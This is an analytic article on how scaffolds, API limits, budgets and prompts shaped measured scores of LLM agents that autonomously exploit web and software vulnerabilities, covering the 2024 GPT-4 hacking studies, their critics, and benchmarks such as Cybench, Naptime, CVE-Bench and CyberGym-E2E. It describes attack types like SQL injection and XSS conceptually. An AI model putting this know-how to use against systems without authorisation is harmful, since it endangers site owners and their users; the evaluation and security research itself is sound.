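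A run expired about ten minutes after its creation. The website study adopted this limit and counted an attempt as failed if the agent had not reached its goal within ten minutes. The longest successful attacks took 48 function calls, which leaves an average of 12.5 seconds per call for the model to respond, the tool to run and the website to load. LangChain checked the run's status once a second, which could add as much as one second to each turn.

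The study's scores therefore depended partly on speed. If OpenAI's servers had been slower on the day of the test, the same agent might have completed fewer steps and solved fewer tasks. A faster model would have had an advantage even if its judgement were no better. The thread remained after the run ended, so an experimenter could in principle have avoided the limit by starting a new run on it. Ten minutes is a reasonable budget, but the limit came from OpenAI's settings and was unrelated to how long an attacker might be willing to wait.

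An expired run could also be left out of the results or misclassified. LangChain's code raised an error for any run that ended with a status other than "completed" or "requires action". An evaluation program might count that error as a failed attempt, discard the run or retry it, and each choice gives a different success rate. The website study's rule was clear, but reporting expired runs separately would have shown how many failures came from the time limit.

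The API also limited tool responses to 512 kB, and several pages in the study of known flaws were larger than that. The agent could not read those pages whole, so it had to pick out buttons and forms with CSS selectors, short expressions that identify elements of a web page. The successful run of 100 steps was on a WordPress site with such pages, and the agent spent 70 of those steps on navigation. Fang and colleagues attribute the navigation to WordPress's complicated layout, so the size limit probably explains only some of it. Removing the limit might not have helped much, because 512 kB is about 128,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token, enough to fill the largest GPT-4 context window of the time. A tool that returned only a page's visible text and controls would have been a better fix.

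The context window may have lowered the zero-day score of Fang and colleagues' agent. The agent took an average of 21.3 actions in the zero-day setting, slightly fewer than the 24.3 it took in the one-day setting, although one would expect it to take more. The researchers suspected that the length of the context window was partly responsible. The ten-minute expiry could also have produced this pattern, as could the agent giving up early, and the averages don't show which explanation is right. If either limit was responsible, the zero-day score understates what GPT-4 could have done with a longer context window or more time.

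### Shutdown and successors

OpenAI launched the Assistants API as a beta in November 2023. It released a second version in April 2024 and shut down the first on 18 December 2024. In March 2025 it introduced the Responses API and announced that it would retire the Assistants API once the new API had matching features. In *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*, a developer quotes OpenAI as giving a target of the first half of 2026.

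On 26 August 2025, OpenAI gave developers a year's formal notice that it would close the Assistants API, which shut down on 26 August 2026. OpenAI described assistants as an early attempt at agents that predated reasoning models, and pointed out that the Responses API preserves GPT-5's reasoning between turns. Microsoft planned to retire its Azure version on the same day, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026), so developers could not avoid the shutdown by moving to Azure.

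OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* matches each old object with a new one:

| Assistants API | Successor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Prompt | Developers create it in OpenAI's dashboard and can keep several versions |
| Thread | Conversation | It stores tool calls and tool outputs as well as messages |
| Run | Response | The developer's code manages the tool loop explicitly |
| Run step | Item | It can be a message, a tool call, an output or other data |

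OpenAI's *Deprecations* already schedules the first of these successors, reusable prompts, for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and tells developers to move the prompts' contents into their own code.

The larger change is that the developer's application handles the tool loop, retries and pruning of history, according to the guide. This takes more work, but it lets an evaluator record the exact rule for shortening the history and what the model received on each turn.

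### Why nobody can rerun the 2024 agents as built

The original GPT-4 agents no longer run, even for someone who has their code, because the Assistants API has closed, although their LangChain layer is still available in `langchain-classic`. The request that retrieved messages from old threads no longer works, and OpenAI provided no automated tool for moving those threads. Unless the researchers saved their own logs, nobody can check which runs expired or how long the histories became.

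The model is being retired as well. The study of known flaws gives 6 November 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4 it used, which suggests the version was `gpt-4-1106-preview`. OpenAI lists two shutdown dates for that version, 26 March and 23 October 2026. According to OpenAI, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but they would still have to run GPT-4 in a new scaffold.

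Much of the old scaffold is easy to imitate. The loop is short, and anyone replicating it can impose a ten-minute limit and reject tool responses above 512 kB. Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompts but offered them to researchers on request. The rule for shortening histories is harder to recover, because OpenAI described it inconsistently and the service that applied it is gone. This probably matters little for tasks that took a dozen actions on small pages, but it could matter much more for the longest runs, which had the most history to cut.

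If someone rebuilt the agent on the Responses API with a current model and it exploited more of the 15 vulnerabilities, the gain could come from the model, from reasoning preserved between turns, from better handling of long histories, or from a combination of these. While the Assistants API and the Responses API were both running, an evaluator could have measured the effect of the change in scaffold by testing the same version of GPT-4 in each. An evaluator could still test a current model in an imitation of the old scaffold and in a new one, but this would measure the difference for that model, which may have been trained to need less help than GPT-4 did.

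The open-source models' zero scores are easier to check than the successes, because the models' weights are public and they never depended on the Assistants API. Someone could rerun these models in the old LangChain executor, with its handling of malformed replies turned on, to see whether they still fail every task.

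## The 2024 demonstrations with GPT-4

Between February and June 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three studies in which GPT-4 agents attacked software without human help. In the website study, one agent attacked sites the researchers had built. In the one-day study, one agent received public descriptions of flaws in real software and tried to exploit them. In the team study, several agents worked together without such descriptions.

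### Websites built for the test

The website study used 15 isolated sites, each with a working database and a known flaw. For each flaw, Fang and colleagues set a goal, such as stealing private user information, and gave the agent five attempts. Several flaws allowed SQL injection, in which a site passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. Others allowed cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, or cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a logged-in user's browser sends a request the user didn't intend.

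The agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once, a pass@5 of 73.3%, and succeeded in 42.7% of individual attempts. The researchers rated the difficulty of each flaw themselves, and adding up their results for each flaw gives this breakdown:

| Difficulty | Flaws | Exploited at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 4 | 17 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 13 of 30 |
| Hard | 5 | 2 | 2 of 25 |
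| All | 15 | 11 | 32 of 75 |

The agent succeeded in 42.7% of its attempts and exploited 73.3% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. If every flaw had been equally difficult, that success rate would have led it to exploit about 94% of them. The actual figure was lower because its successes clustered on the easier flaws. It exploited two flaws in every attempt and never exploited four others.

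For three of the 11 flaws it exploited, including both of the hard ones, the agent succeeded in only one of five attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a flaw fails all five attempts about a third of the time, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have produced nine or ten exploited flaws instead of 11.

Fang and colleagues also ran the agent on about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found one XSS flaw, on a site that held no personal information. Nobody knows how many of the sites had a flaw to find, so the agent's success rate can't be calculated. The result does suggest that the laboratory score is a poor guide to how the agent would perform on the open web.

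### What the prompt and documents contributed

Of the three studies, only the website study measured how much its single agent depended on the text the researchers supplied. The text was the six documents on web hacking and a detailed prompt that encouraged the agent to be creative and to change strategy when one failed. When both were removed, GPT-4's pass@5 fell from 73.3% to about 13% (two of the 15 flaws). A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

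Removing the documents alone hurt more than simplifying the prompt alone. In both cases the agent exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. The result for the hard flaws is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full agent had succeeded in only two of 25 attempts, once on each of two flaws. If its true success rate on those two flaws was 20%, it would have failed all ten attempts at them about 11% of the time with no change to the scaffold.

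The documents also covered three kinds of flaw that made up eight of the 15 in the test. Two documents were about SQL injection, two about XSS and one about server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send a request on their behalf. According to Fang and colleagues, none of the documents contained instructions for the particular sites, but the same documents would probably help less with other kinds of flaw.

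The researchers describe the prompt as their best-performing one, which implies that they compared several. If they compared them on the same 15 sites, the 73.3% is probably somewhat too high, because they would have tuned the scaffold on the tasks they then used to score it.

The ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) left the tools and the Assistants API in place, because the agent needed both to interact with a website. They therefore measure the value of written guidance within one loop, but can't show whether another loop would have done better.

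### Known flaws in real software

For the one-day study, Fang and colleagues chose real open-source software whose flaws they could reproduce, including WordPress plug-ins, Python packages and a container management program. Fourteen of the 15 tasks came from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper on a timing attack against online shops. Two of the 14 share a catalogue entry, so the sample is slightly less varied than it appears.

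Besides using a browser, a terminal and a code interpreter, this agent could edit files and search the web. Its prompt was 1,056 tokens long, and its code was 91 lines long, including debugging and logging. With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) within five attempts, while the other nine models exploited none. GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of its individual attempts.

GPT-4's two failures may have had more to do with the scaffold than with the model. On Iris, a web application whose menus depend heavily on JavaScript, the agent tried to use forms and buttons before taking the steps that made them available. For Hertzbeat, a monitoring tool, the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt was in English, which the researchers suspected had confused the agent. They could easily have tested both explanations by giving the agent a better browser tool and a translated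 description.

Without the CVE descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It correctly identified five but could not exploit four of them, so finding flaws was not its only difficulty. The researchers noticed that it usually picked one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider other types. They suggested that a separate planner and subagents might help, and the team study adopted this design.

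### Checking the one-day numbers

If all 15 flaws had been equally difficult, an agent that succeeded in 40% of its attempts would have exploited about 14 of them (92%) with retries. The agent came close, exploiting 13. Its successes must therefore have been spread fairly evenly over the flaws, unlike those in the website study. The agent failed in most of its attempts, and it exploited nearly every flaw largely because it could retry.

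With only 15 flaws, the score is also imprecise. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 62% to 96% for 13 successes out of 15, and about 1% to 30% for one out of 15. These ranges don't overlap, so the description clearly made a difference. But the samples are too small to reliably distinguish 86.7% from the website study's 73.3%, even if the two sets of flaws had been comparable. The intervals also treat the flaws as a random sample, although the researchers selected those they could reproduce, and the calculation can't correct for that selection.

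Fang and colleagues report that without descriptions, GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws that were past its knowledge cutoff. This figure doesn't fit the data, because there were 11 such flaws, and five out of 11 is 45.5% while six is 54.5%. The researchers may have mistakenly divided five by nine, the number of post-cutoff flaws that the agent exploited when it had the descriptions, which does give 55.6%. If so, all five of the flaws that GPT-4 identified were past its cutoff, and it identified none of the four older ones. This would be evidence against the idea that it was remembering catalogue entries from its training, although five flaws are too few to be conclusive.

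### From one agent to a team

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) divided the work among three kinds of agent. A planner explores the website and decides what to investigate. A manager chooses which specialists to send and gives them information from earlier runs. Four of the six specialists each handle one type of flaw (XSS, SQL injection, CSRF or flaws in page templates), one operates the vulnerability scanner ZAP, and one does general web hacking. Each specialist has its own prompt and five or six documents. If one makes no progress, the manager can send another, so no single agent has to abandon its approach and start again.

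The researchers describe a run on a content management system in which the planner sent the XSS specialist three times. The first attempt produced only a list of ideas, the second found a flaw other than the one in the catalogue, and the third exploited the intended one. The planner then tried the SQL specialist without success. It next sent the CSRF specialist with narrower instructions based on the earlier attempts, and this specialist exploited a second catalogued flaw. The agents had received login details for the site, so the "zero-day" setting still gave them some information at the start.

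All the flaws came from 2024, after the training data of the GPT-4 version used. The researchers report some results only as ratios, but most of these convert to whole numbers of flaws:

| Agent | Flaws exploited within five attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with the CVE description | 11 of 15 | – |
| Team | 8 of 15 | 33% |
| Team without documents | 5 of 15 | About 8% |
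| Team with one general agent in place of the specialists | 4 of 15 | About 8% |
| Single agent | 3 of 15 | About 7% |
| ZAP and Metasploit scanners | 0 of 15 | 0% |

On the new set of flaws, the team exploited 53% within five attempts (pass@5) and the single agent 20%, a ratio of about 2.7. The team's success rate per attempt was 4.5 times the single agent's. That is an increase of 350%, but New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* called the team "550% more efficient". The 7% from the one-day study was measured on different flaws, so comparing it with the team's 53% would overstate the improvement as almost eightfold.

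The difference between eight exploited flaws and three is also not conclusive on its own. The evidence for the team is strongest if it exploited the same three flaws as the single agent and five more. Even then, two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The larger difference in success per attempt makes a real improvement likely, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

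The ablations suggest that dividing the work was not enough by itself. When a general agent replaced the specialists but the planner and manager remained, the team exploited only one more flaw than the single agent. Without documents, it exploited two more. The improvement seems to have required the team structure, specialist prompts and documents together, and people had written or chosen much of that content for the types of flaw in the test. The team also received web pages with irrelevant code removed, and the researchers did not test how much this contributed.

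The figures vary within and between versions of the paper. The first version refers to 15 vulnerabilities but lists 14, and its cost section uses a success rate of 18% per attempt, not 33%. Fang and colleagues' revised version of March 2025 uses 14 vulnerabilities and gives a pass@5 of 42% and a success rate of 18%. Press coverage in 2024 repeated the original 53%.

Better planning could not have solved every task. One flaw in a ticket reservation system involved a web address that appeared nowhere on the site. The single agent had exploited this flaw in the one-day study, when it was given the description, but the team never found it.

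### What the attacks cost

Fang and colleagues calculated the cost of a run from its token count. In the one-day study, the average run used 347,000 input tokens at $10 per million and 1,700 output tokens at $30 per million. That comes to $3.47 plus $0.05, or $3.52. At a success rate of 40%, the cost per success is $3.52 / 0.4 = $8.80.

Input tokens accounted for nearly all of the cost, because the tools often returned whole web pages or long terminal logs. The 1,056-token prompt, sent at each of about 24 steps, added only roughly 26,000 tokens, or 7% of the input.

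| Study | Cost per run | Success per attempt | Cost per success | Researchers' estimate for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | About $80 |
| One-day | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | $25 |
| Team | $4.39 | 18% | $24.39 | $75 |

At the 33% success rate in the paper's main results, the team's cost per success would be about $13 instead of $24.39.

These calculations count every successful attempt, so exploiting the same flaw five times counts as five successes. All 75 runs in the one-day study would have cost $264 at the average price, or about $20 for each of the 13 different flaws exploited, which is much closer to the $25 estimated for a person. An attacker who stopped at the first success would pay less, but one who didn't know which flaws the agent couldn't exploit would keep paying for failed attempts.

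The costs of human labor are rough estimates based on a rate of $50 an hour. The researchers assumed 30 minutes per flaw in the one-day study and 90 minutes to explore a site in the team study. For the website study, they assumed five checks of 20 minutes each, after trying several of the attacks themselves. None of these figures comes from a timed trial with security professionals, and Fang and colleagues present them as signs of a trend. The estimates are too uncertain to support a precise claim such as "2.8 times cheaper".

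### The critics and the researchers' answers

The one-day study attracted wide attention. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) claimed that GPT-4 agents could exploit "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems". The evidence for this claim was 13 flaws in open-source software, chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce.

Three days later the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a detailed response, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He pointed out that researchers and companies report thousands of CVEs a year, so 15 are a very small subset. His main objection concerned the agent's web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the National Vulnerability Database. He thought the agent had probably found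 and run existing exploits rather than working out its own from the descriptions.

This objection also suggests another explanation for the drop from 87% to 7%. Fang and colleagues took the drop as evidence that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But a CVE description also works well as a search query. An agent that doesn't know which flaw it is looking for can't look up the exploit, so GPT-4 may have done worse without the description because it could no longer find a published exploit. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* reported that the agent needed the full description and further information from the links in it, which fits Rohlf's reading.

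Rohlf did not prove that the agent copied exploits, because he had no logs of its runs. His test of GPT-4 without web search covered only one vulnerability. GPT-4 failed because the CVE description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained, but an agent with a terminal and many attempts might have found that detail by experiment. Public exploits also cannot fully explain GPT-4's success, because GPT-3.5 had the same tools, including web search, and exploited nothing. Finding and adapting an exploit evidently took some ability that GPT-3.5 lacked.

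How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. Real attackers can search the web, so researchers estimating the danger to unpatched systems have good reason to leave search on. To test whether GPT-4 can develop an exploit from a description, they need to turn search off or at least check the logs for what the agent found. Fang and colleagues did not report a run of the one-day agent without search.

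In the team study, Fang and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by checking by hand that the agents did not look up the flaws, through search engines or otherwise. If those checks were thorough, copying doesn't explain the team's successes. *AutoPentest* (2025) acknowledges this precaution but questions the use of "zero-day" for flaws that were already public. Fang and colleagues use the term for flaws unknown to whoever runs the system and admit that definitions vary.

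The comparison with scanners is weaker than their score of zero suggests. In the one-day study, the researchers could not run ZAP or Metasploit on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they acknowledge that these programs cannot exploit flaws autonomously. Rohlf's *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), an earlier response to the website study, criticized the study for omitting a comparison with sqlmap or Burp, established tools that can find and exploit many of the same kinds of flaw. The team study did not add either tool as a baseline, and its agents were not given sqlmap because it did not work within the Assistants API's ten-minute limit.

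Rohlf also objected to the secrecy. Fang and colleagues offered their prompts only on request, and in the one-day study they said OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts. Rohlf replied that the attacks were not new, that criminals probably had similar tools already, and that defenders benefit from open discussion. Both sides have a point about the risk of publication, but the secrecy makes the scores much harder to interpret. In the website study, the prompt and documents raised the number of flaws exploited from two to 11, and outsiders can't examine either.

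Rohlf also saw little evidence that language models could exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a fair judgement in April 2024, but it no longer holds. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox security patches.

### Model and scaffold in the three studies

One verified success is enough to prove that an agent can do something, so objections about sample size don't affect the finding that GPT-4, with simple tools and some written guidance, could exploit certain web flaws on its own. The scores are lower bounds on GPT-4's ability to exploit those flaws, except where the researchers may have tuned the prompt on the test itself or the agent may have copied an exploit.

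A failure is much weaker evidence about a model's ability, because the scaffold may have contributed to it. Fang and colleagues report that many of the open-source models failed on the websites because they could not use the tools correctly. A more forgiving scaffold might have helped them. OpenChat 3.5 used the tools properly and tried the right kind of attack in 25.3% of its attempts, but it never adapted the attack to the site's responses and exploited nothing. Incorrect tool use therefore can't fully explain this model's failure.

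The website study gives the most informative comparison. With the documents and detailed prompt, GPT-4 exploited 11 flaws and GPT-3.5 exploited one. Without that help, GPT-4 exploited two, and nobody tested GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore exploited ten more flaws than GPT-3.5 when both had the help, and could have exploited at most two more when neither did. Most of the 11 successes needed both the better model and the help, so it makes little sense to divide the score between them.

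Kang seems to have held a similar view. According to New Atlas, he called GPT-4's chatbot mode "insufficient for understanding LLM capabilities" and said it could not hack anything by itself.

The agent's loop barely changed between the website study and the one-day study, so comparing them doesn't show how a different loop would have performed with the same model. The team study changed the loop, but also the prompts, the documents and the handling of web pages, so it doesn't isolate the loop's effect either. In the one-day study, Fang and colleagues noticed that Phuong and colleagues had reported much weaker results for their own agent in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt was largely responsible, but neither group had published enough detail about its agent for anyone to check.

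## Comparing scaffolds on security benchmarks

The 2024 studies with GPT-4 could not isolate the effect of the loop. Running one model in several scaffolds on the same security tasks gives better evidence. Most studies that do this find large differences between scaffolds. They also show that it is hard to change only the scaffold.

### Terminals, debuggers and retries

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, players break into deliberately flawed systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from professional competitions. Its standard scaffold had the model reflect and plan as well as issue a shell command. It also tested the best models with three variants, in which the model wrote only the command, worked in a terminal that kept its state between commands, or could search the web.

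The effect of the scaffold depended on the model. According to *Cybench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in the terminal and web search scaffolds than in the standard one, while GPT-4o did worse. Testing both models in only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one of them.

Two months earlier, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, described a scaffold called Naptime. They were responding to CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark on which every model had scored poorly. The benchmark gave the model a program's whole source file and required a single answer with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. Naptime let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. A separate program then checked whether the attempt had succeeded.

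In one group of tests, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Scores run from 0 to 1, with some credit for partial solutions:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
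| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Glazunov and Brand describe the improvement as "up to 20x", which compares Meta's published score of 0.05 from one attempt with their own score of 1.00 from 20 attempts. When GPT-4 Turbo had 20 attempts in both setups, its score improved fivefold. A single attempt in Naptime still scored far higher than 20 attempts with the original prompt, so the scaffold made a large difference.

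The two weaker models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit from a complex set of tools, since it has to chain several tool calls without a mistake. However, like Meta, they did not say in the prompt that the program contained a vulnerability. When they added an instruction to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, which means the missing instruction accounted for much of the apparent lack of ability.

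In the second group of tests, the model had to crash a program through a memory error, and the scaffold mattered less. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in one attempt with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand then added AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors a program might otherwise survive, and the score doubled to 0.32 with no change to the agent. Naptime raised it only to 0.36. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse in Naptime (0.26) than with the original prompt and AddressSanitizer (0.28). With retries, Naptime had a clear advantage for all four models. Over 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in Naptime and 0.42 without it.

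Many of the test programs crashed on any unexpected character, so some of these successes did not involve the intended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it, and the gap between the two scores shrank by a third.

The length of each attempt also mattered. On the tests that still had the shortcut, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.68 over 40 attempts of 16 steps. It scored 0.76 over 20 attempts of 32 steps, apparently on the same tests. Both budgets allow at most 640 steps in total, so the model seems to have used those steps better in longer attempts.

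### A simple loop against a team and AutoGPT

Zhu and colleagues built CVE-Bench from flaws in real web applications, which are much closer to the software that organisations run than CTF puzzles and small generated programs are. They used it to compare three scaffolds with GPT-4o. The 40 flaws come from catalogue entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The applications are free and open-source, and include 12 content management systems and seven AI programs. Each scaffold had 30 rounds per attempt and five attempts per task.

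Cy-Agent is the simple ReAct-style loop from Cybench. T-Agent is the 2024 team of supervisor and specialist agents. Zhu and colleagues added sqlmap to it, a program that automatically detects and exploits SQL injection. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that summarises the last result, criticises its own reasoning and plans before each action.

Zhu and colleagues report in their results section that agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. The abstract gives only the 13%, without naming the setting, and the introduction gives 13% as the team's score in the one-day setting. AutoGPT did worse with the description than without it, so the 25% can't be its score. By elimination, the 25% seems to be the team's score, which contradicts the introduction.

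The discrepancy affects how strong the evidence from the comparison is. According to the introduction, the simple loop exploited 2.5% of the flaws in the one-day setting, or one of the 40. If the team exploited five, two equally good scaffolds would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if it exploited ten.

A later paper, *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the team's lead. It tested both scaffolds on CVE-Bench with four newer models, and the team solved more tasks in all eight comparisons, although the margin was only one to five tasks and the step limits differed.

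Zhu and colleagues think the simple loop trailed because its designers built it for CTF tasks, which have one clear target. A web application may have dozens of pages and no sign of which one is vulnerable, so the agent has to explore. Even with a description it must try several approaches, because the descriptions are short and general. A supervisor can send a different specialist when one approach fails, and AutoGPT's self-criticism has a similar effect. In one run, AutoGPT contacted the wrong port, then noticed and corrected the error. Cy-Agent tended to scan every port of the target even though the task specified which one to use.

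This explanation rests on the agents' logs. Zhu and colleagues did not remove the self-criticism from AutoGPT or add it to Cy-Agent, so they can't separate its effect from the other differences between the two agents.

AutoGPT's better score without the description came from CVE-Bench's scoring, which accepts any of the eight goals through any flaw. Without a description, AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. With a description, it had a reason to concentrate on the harder one. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a payroll system whose catalogued flaw is on an inner page, while its login form has a similar flaw that is easier to find. AutoGPT got in through the login form. (Confusingly, their case study labels this a one-day run, so in this case the description didn't stop the agent from finding the easier flaw.)

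The two settings also used different instructions. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues published, only the zero-day prompt instructed the agent not to stop until it had achieved a goal. This difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because AutoGPT used about 20% more input tokens when it had the description, so it doesn't seem to have given up sooner without that instruction. With only 40 tasks, chance could account for some of the reversal.

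The zero-day score measures whether an agent can find any usable flaw in an application, while the one-day score comes closer to measuring whether it can exploit a particular one. The difference between the scores therefore reflects more than the benefit of giving the agent a description of the vulnerability.

### From 13% to 90% on CVE-Bench

Scores on CVE-Bench have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives scores of 90% for that model and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Both were tested in the zero-day setting without access to the applications' source code. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking places it below GPT-5.3-Codex and above GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same test.

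The protocols behind these scores differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhu and colleagues | OpenAI | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | 34 of the 40 | 40 |
| Version of CVE-Bench | Original | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Score reported | Success within five attempts | Average success in one attempt, from three runs | Success within four attempts |
| Scaffold | Three, compared | Not named | Simple loop and team |
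| Step limit | 30 rounds | Not given | 30 for the loop; the team's own default |
| Best zero-day score with these scaffolds | 13% | 90% | 35% |

OpenAI left out six tasks because of technical problems setting up the benchmark, but GPT-5.3-Codex would still have scored more than 75% if it had failed all six. OpenAI also used pass@1, which is stricter than the pass@5 used for GPT-4o. The improvement over GPT-4o is therefore real and very large. But the model, the scaffold and probably the number of steps all changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model.

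A single ranking of these results would be misleading. Fan and colleagues report that Kimi-K2.5 scored 35% in the team scaffold and 22.5% in the simple loop, so a table with one score per model would omit one of these results. The early version of CVE-Bench also had grading faults, so even scores for the same agent may not be comparable across versions.

Comparisons within OpenAI's series are more reliable because OpenAI kept the tasks and scoring the same. Even so, the three-point difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex is only about one task out of 34. With only three or four tasks left to gain, CVE-Bench is no longer much use for finding which scaffold suits a strong model best. OpenAI's security experts consider the vulnerabilities in it relatively straightforward, and OpenAI now uses the benchmark mainly to measure consistency.

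A developer's card can also compare models that ran in different scaffolds. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI in the Codex scaffold, with web search and a limit of 1,000 turns. When the agent gave up, Irregular told it to continue. Irregular also reran its challenges on older models in its own scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 80% for the older GPT-5.2 Thinking. These scores can't show whether the newer model was worse at these challenges or Irregular's scaffold suited them better.

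OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.4 card that its results are a lower bound and that longer attempts or a different scaffold could bring out more ability.

### How an agent reads files

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds on far more tasks. It gave agents the source code of real C and C++ projects with known memory errors. The agent had to find a flaw, write an input that crashed the program, and repair the code without breaking the project's existing tests. The benchmark now has 920 tasks, but the scaffold comparison used the first 615, with limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task.

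Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the tasks from end to end in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source one. That is about 65 tasks against 33, a difference too large to put down to chance. The intermediate results show where it arose:

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in | Found an input that crashes the program | Completed the whole task | Repaired the flaw when given the crash |
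|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18.1% | 10.6% | 77.4% |
| OpenHands | 9.3% | 5.4% | 68.9% |

Nearly all of the difference in final score between the two scaffolds came from how often the agent found a crash. Once it had found one, it completed the rest of the task about 58% of the time in either scaffold. When the agent received the crash and its location at the start, the scaffold mattered much less.

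Shi, Rheem and colleagues attribute this to how the two agents read files. OpenHands often loaded entire files into its context, even when it needed only a small part. Claude Code searched for a name or pattern and read the lines around each match. The typical project in the benchmark has about 1,800 files and 613,000 lines of code, so no agent could read all of it.

Suppose an agent is investigating how a calendar program reads dates, and the relevant function is 40 lines of a 3,000-line file. At ten tokens per line, loading the file adds 30,000 tokens to the history, while reading only the function adds 400. Because the scaffold resends the history each turn, the whole file adds 600,000 input tokens over another 20 turns, while the function adds 8,000. An agent that loads whole files runs out of money or context after examining far less of the program.

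The agent in Claude Code also kept a to-do list, which Shi, Rheem and colleagues say helped it explore systematically and avoid rereading files. OpenHands has a similar feature, but its agent did not actively use it in the default configuration. The researchers did not rerun OpenHands with targeted reading, so they have not shown how much of the gap each habit explains.

A larger budget might also have narrowed the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 reached 10.4% with $5 per task and 10.6% with $10, so the limit barely affected its score. The researchers don't report how the OpenHands score changed with budget. Attempts there were much more expensive, so its 5.4% may be partly a result of the $10 limit.

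### Spending limits

The same limit had a much larger effect on Claude Opus 4.5, which charges more per token. More than half of its attempts reached $10 and ended early. When Shi, Rheem and colleagues removed the spending limit but kept the 90-minute one, its score rose from 19.2% to 34.1%, with the same model in the same scaffold. The full set of end-to-end scores shows how the limit affects a comparison of models:

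| Model | $1 per task | $2 per task | $5 per task | $10 per task | No spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | – |

At $2, Sonnet 4.5 looks nearly three times as capable as Opus 4.5. At $10, Opus 4.5 is well ahead of Sonnet 4.5 but behind the other two models. Without a limit, Opus 4.5 has the highest score in the table, although the other models were not tested without one. A spending limit is a sensible way to measure what someone can achieve for a given amount of money, but the scores depend on companies' prices as well as their models, so a price cut would raise a score without any change in ability.

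Even 34.1% is probably too low an estimate of what Opus 4.5 could do. Without the spending limit, it had completed 13.9% of the tasks after 30 minutes, 23.2% after 60 and 34.1% after 90, when time ran out. It gained more in the last half hour than in the one before, while the other models showed the diminishing returns from longer runs that Shi, Rheem and colleagues describe.

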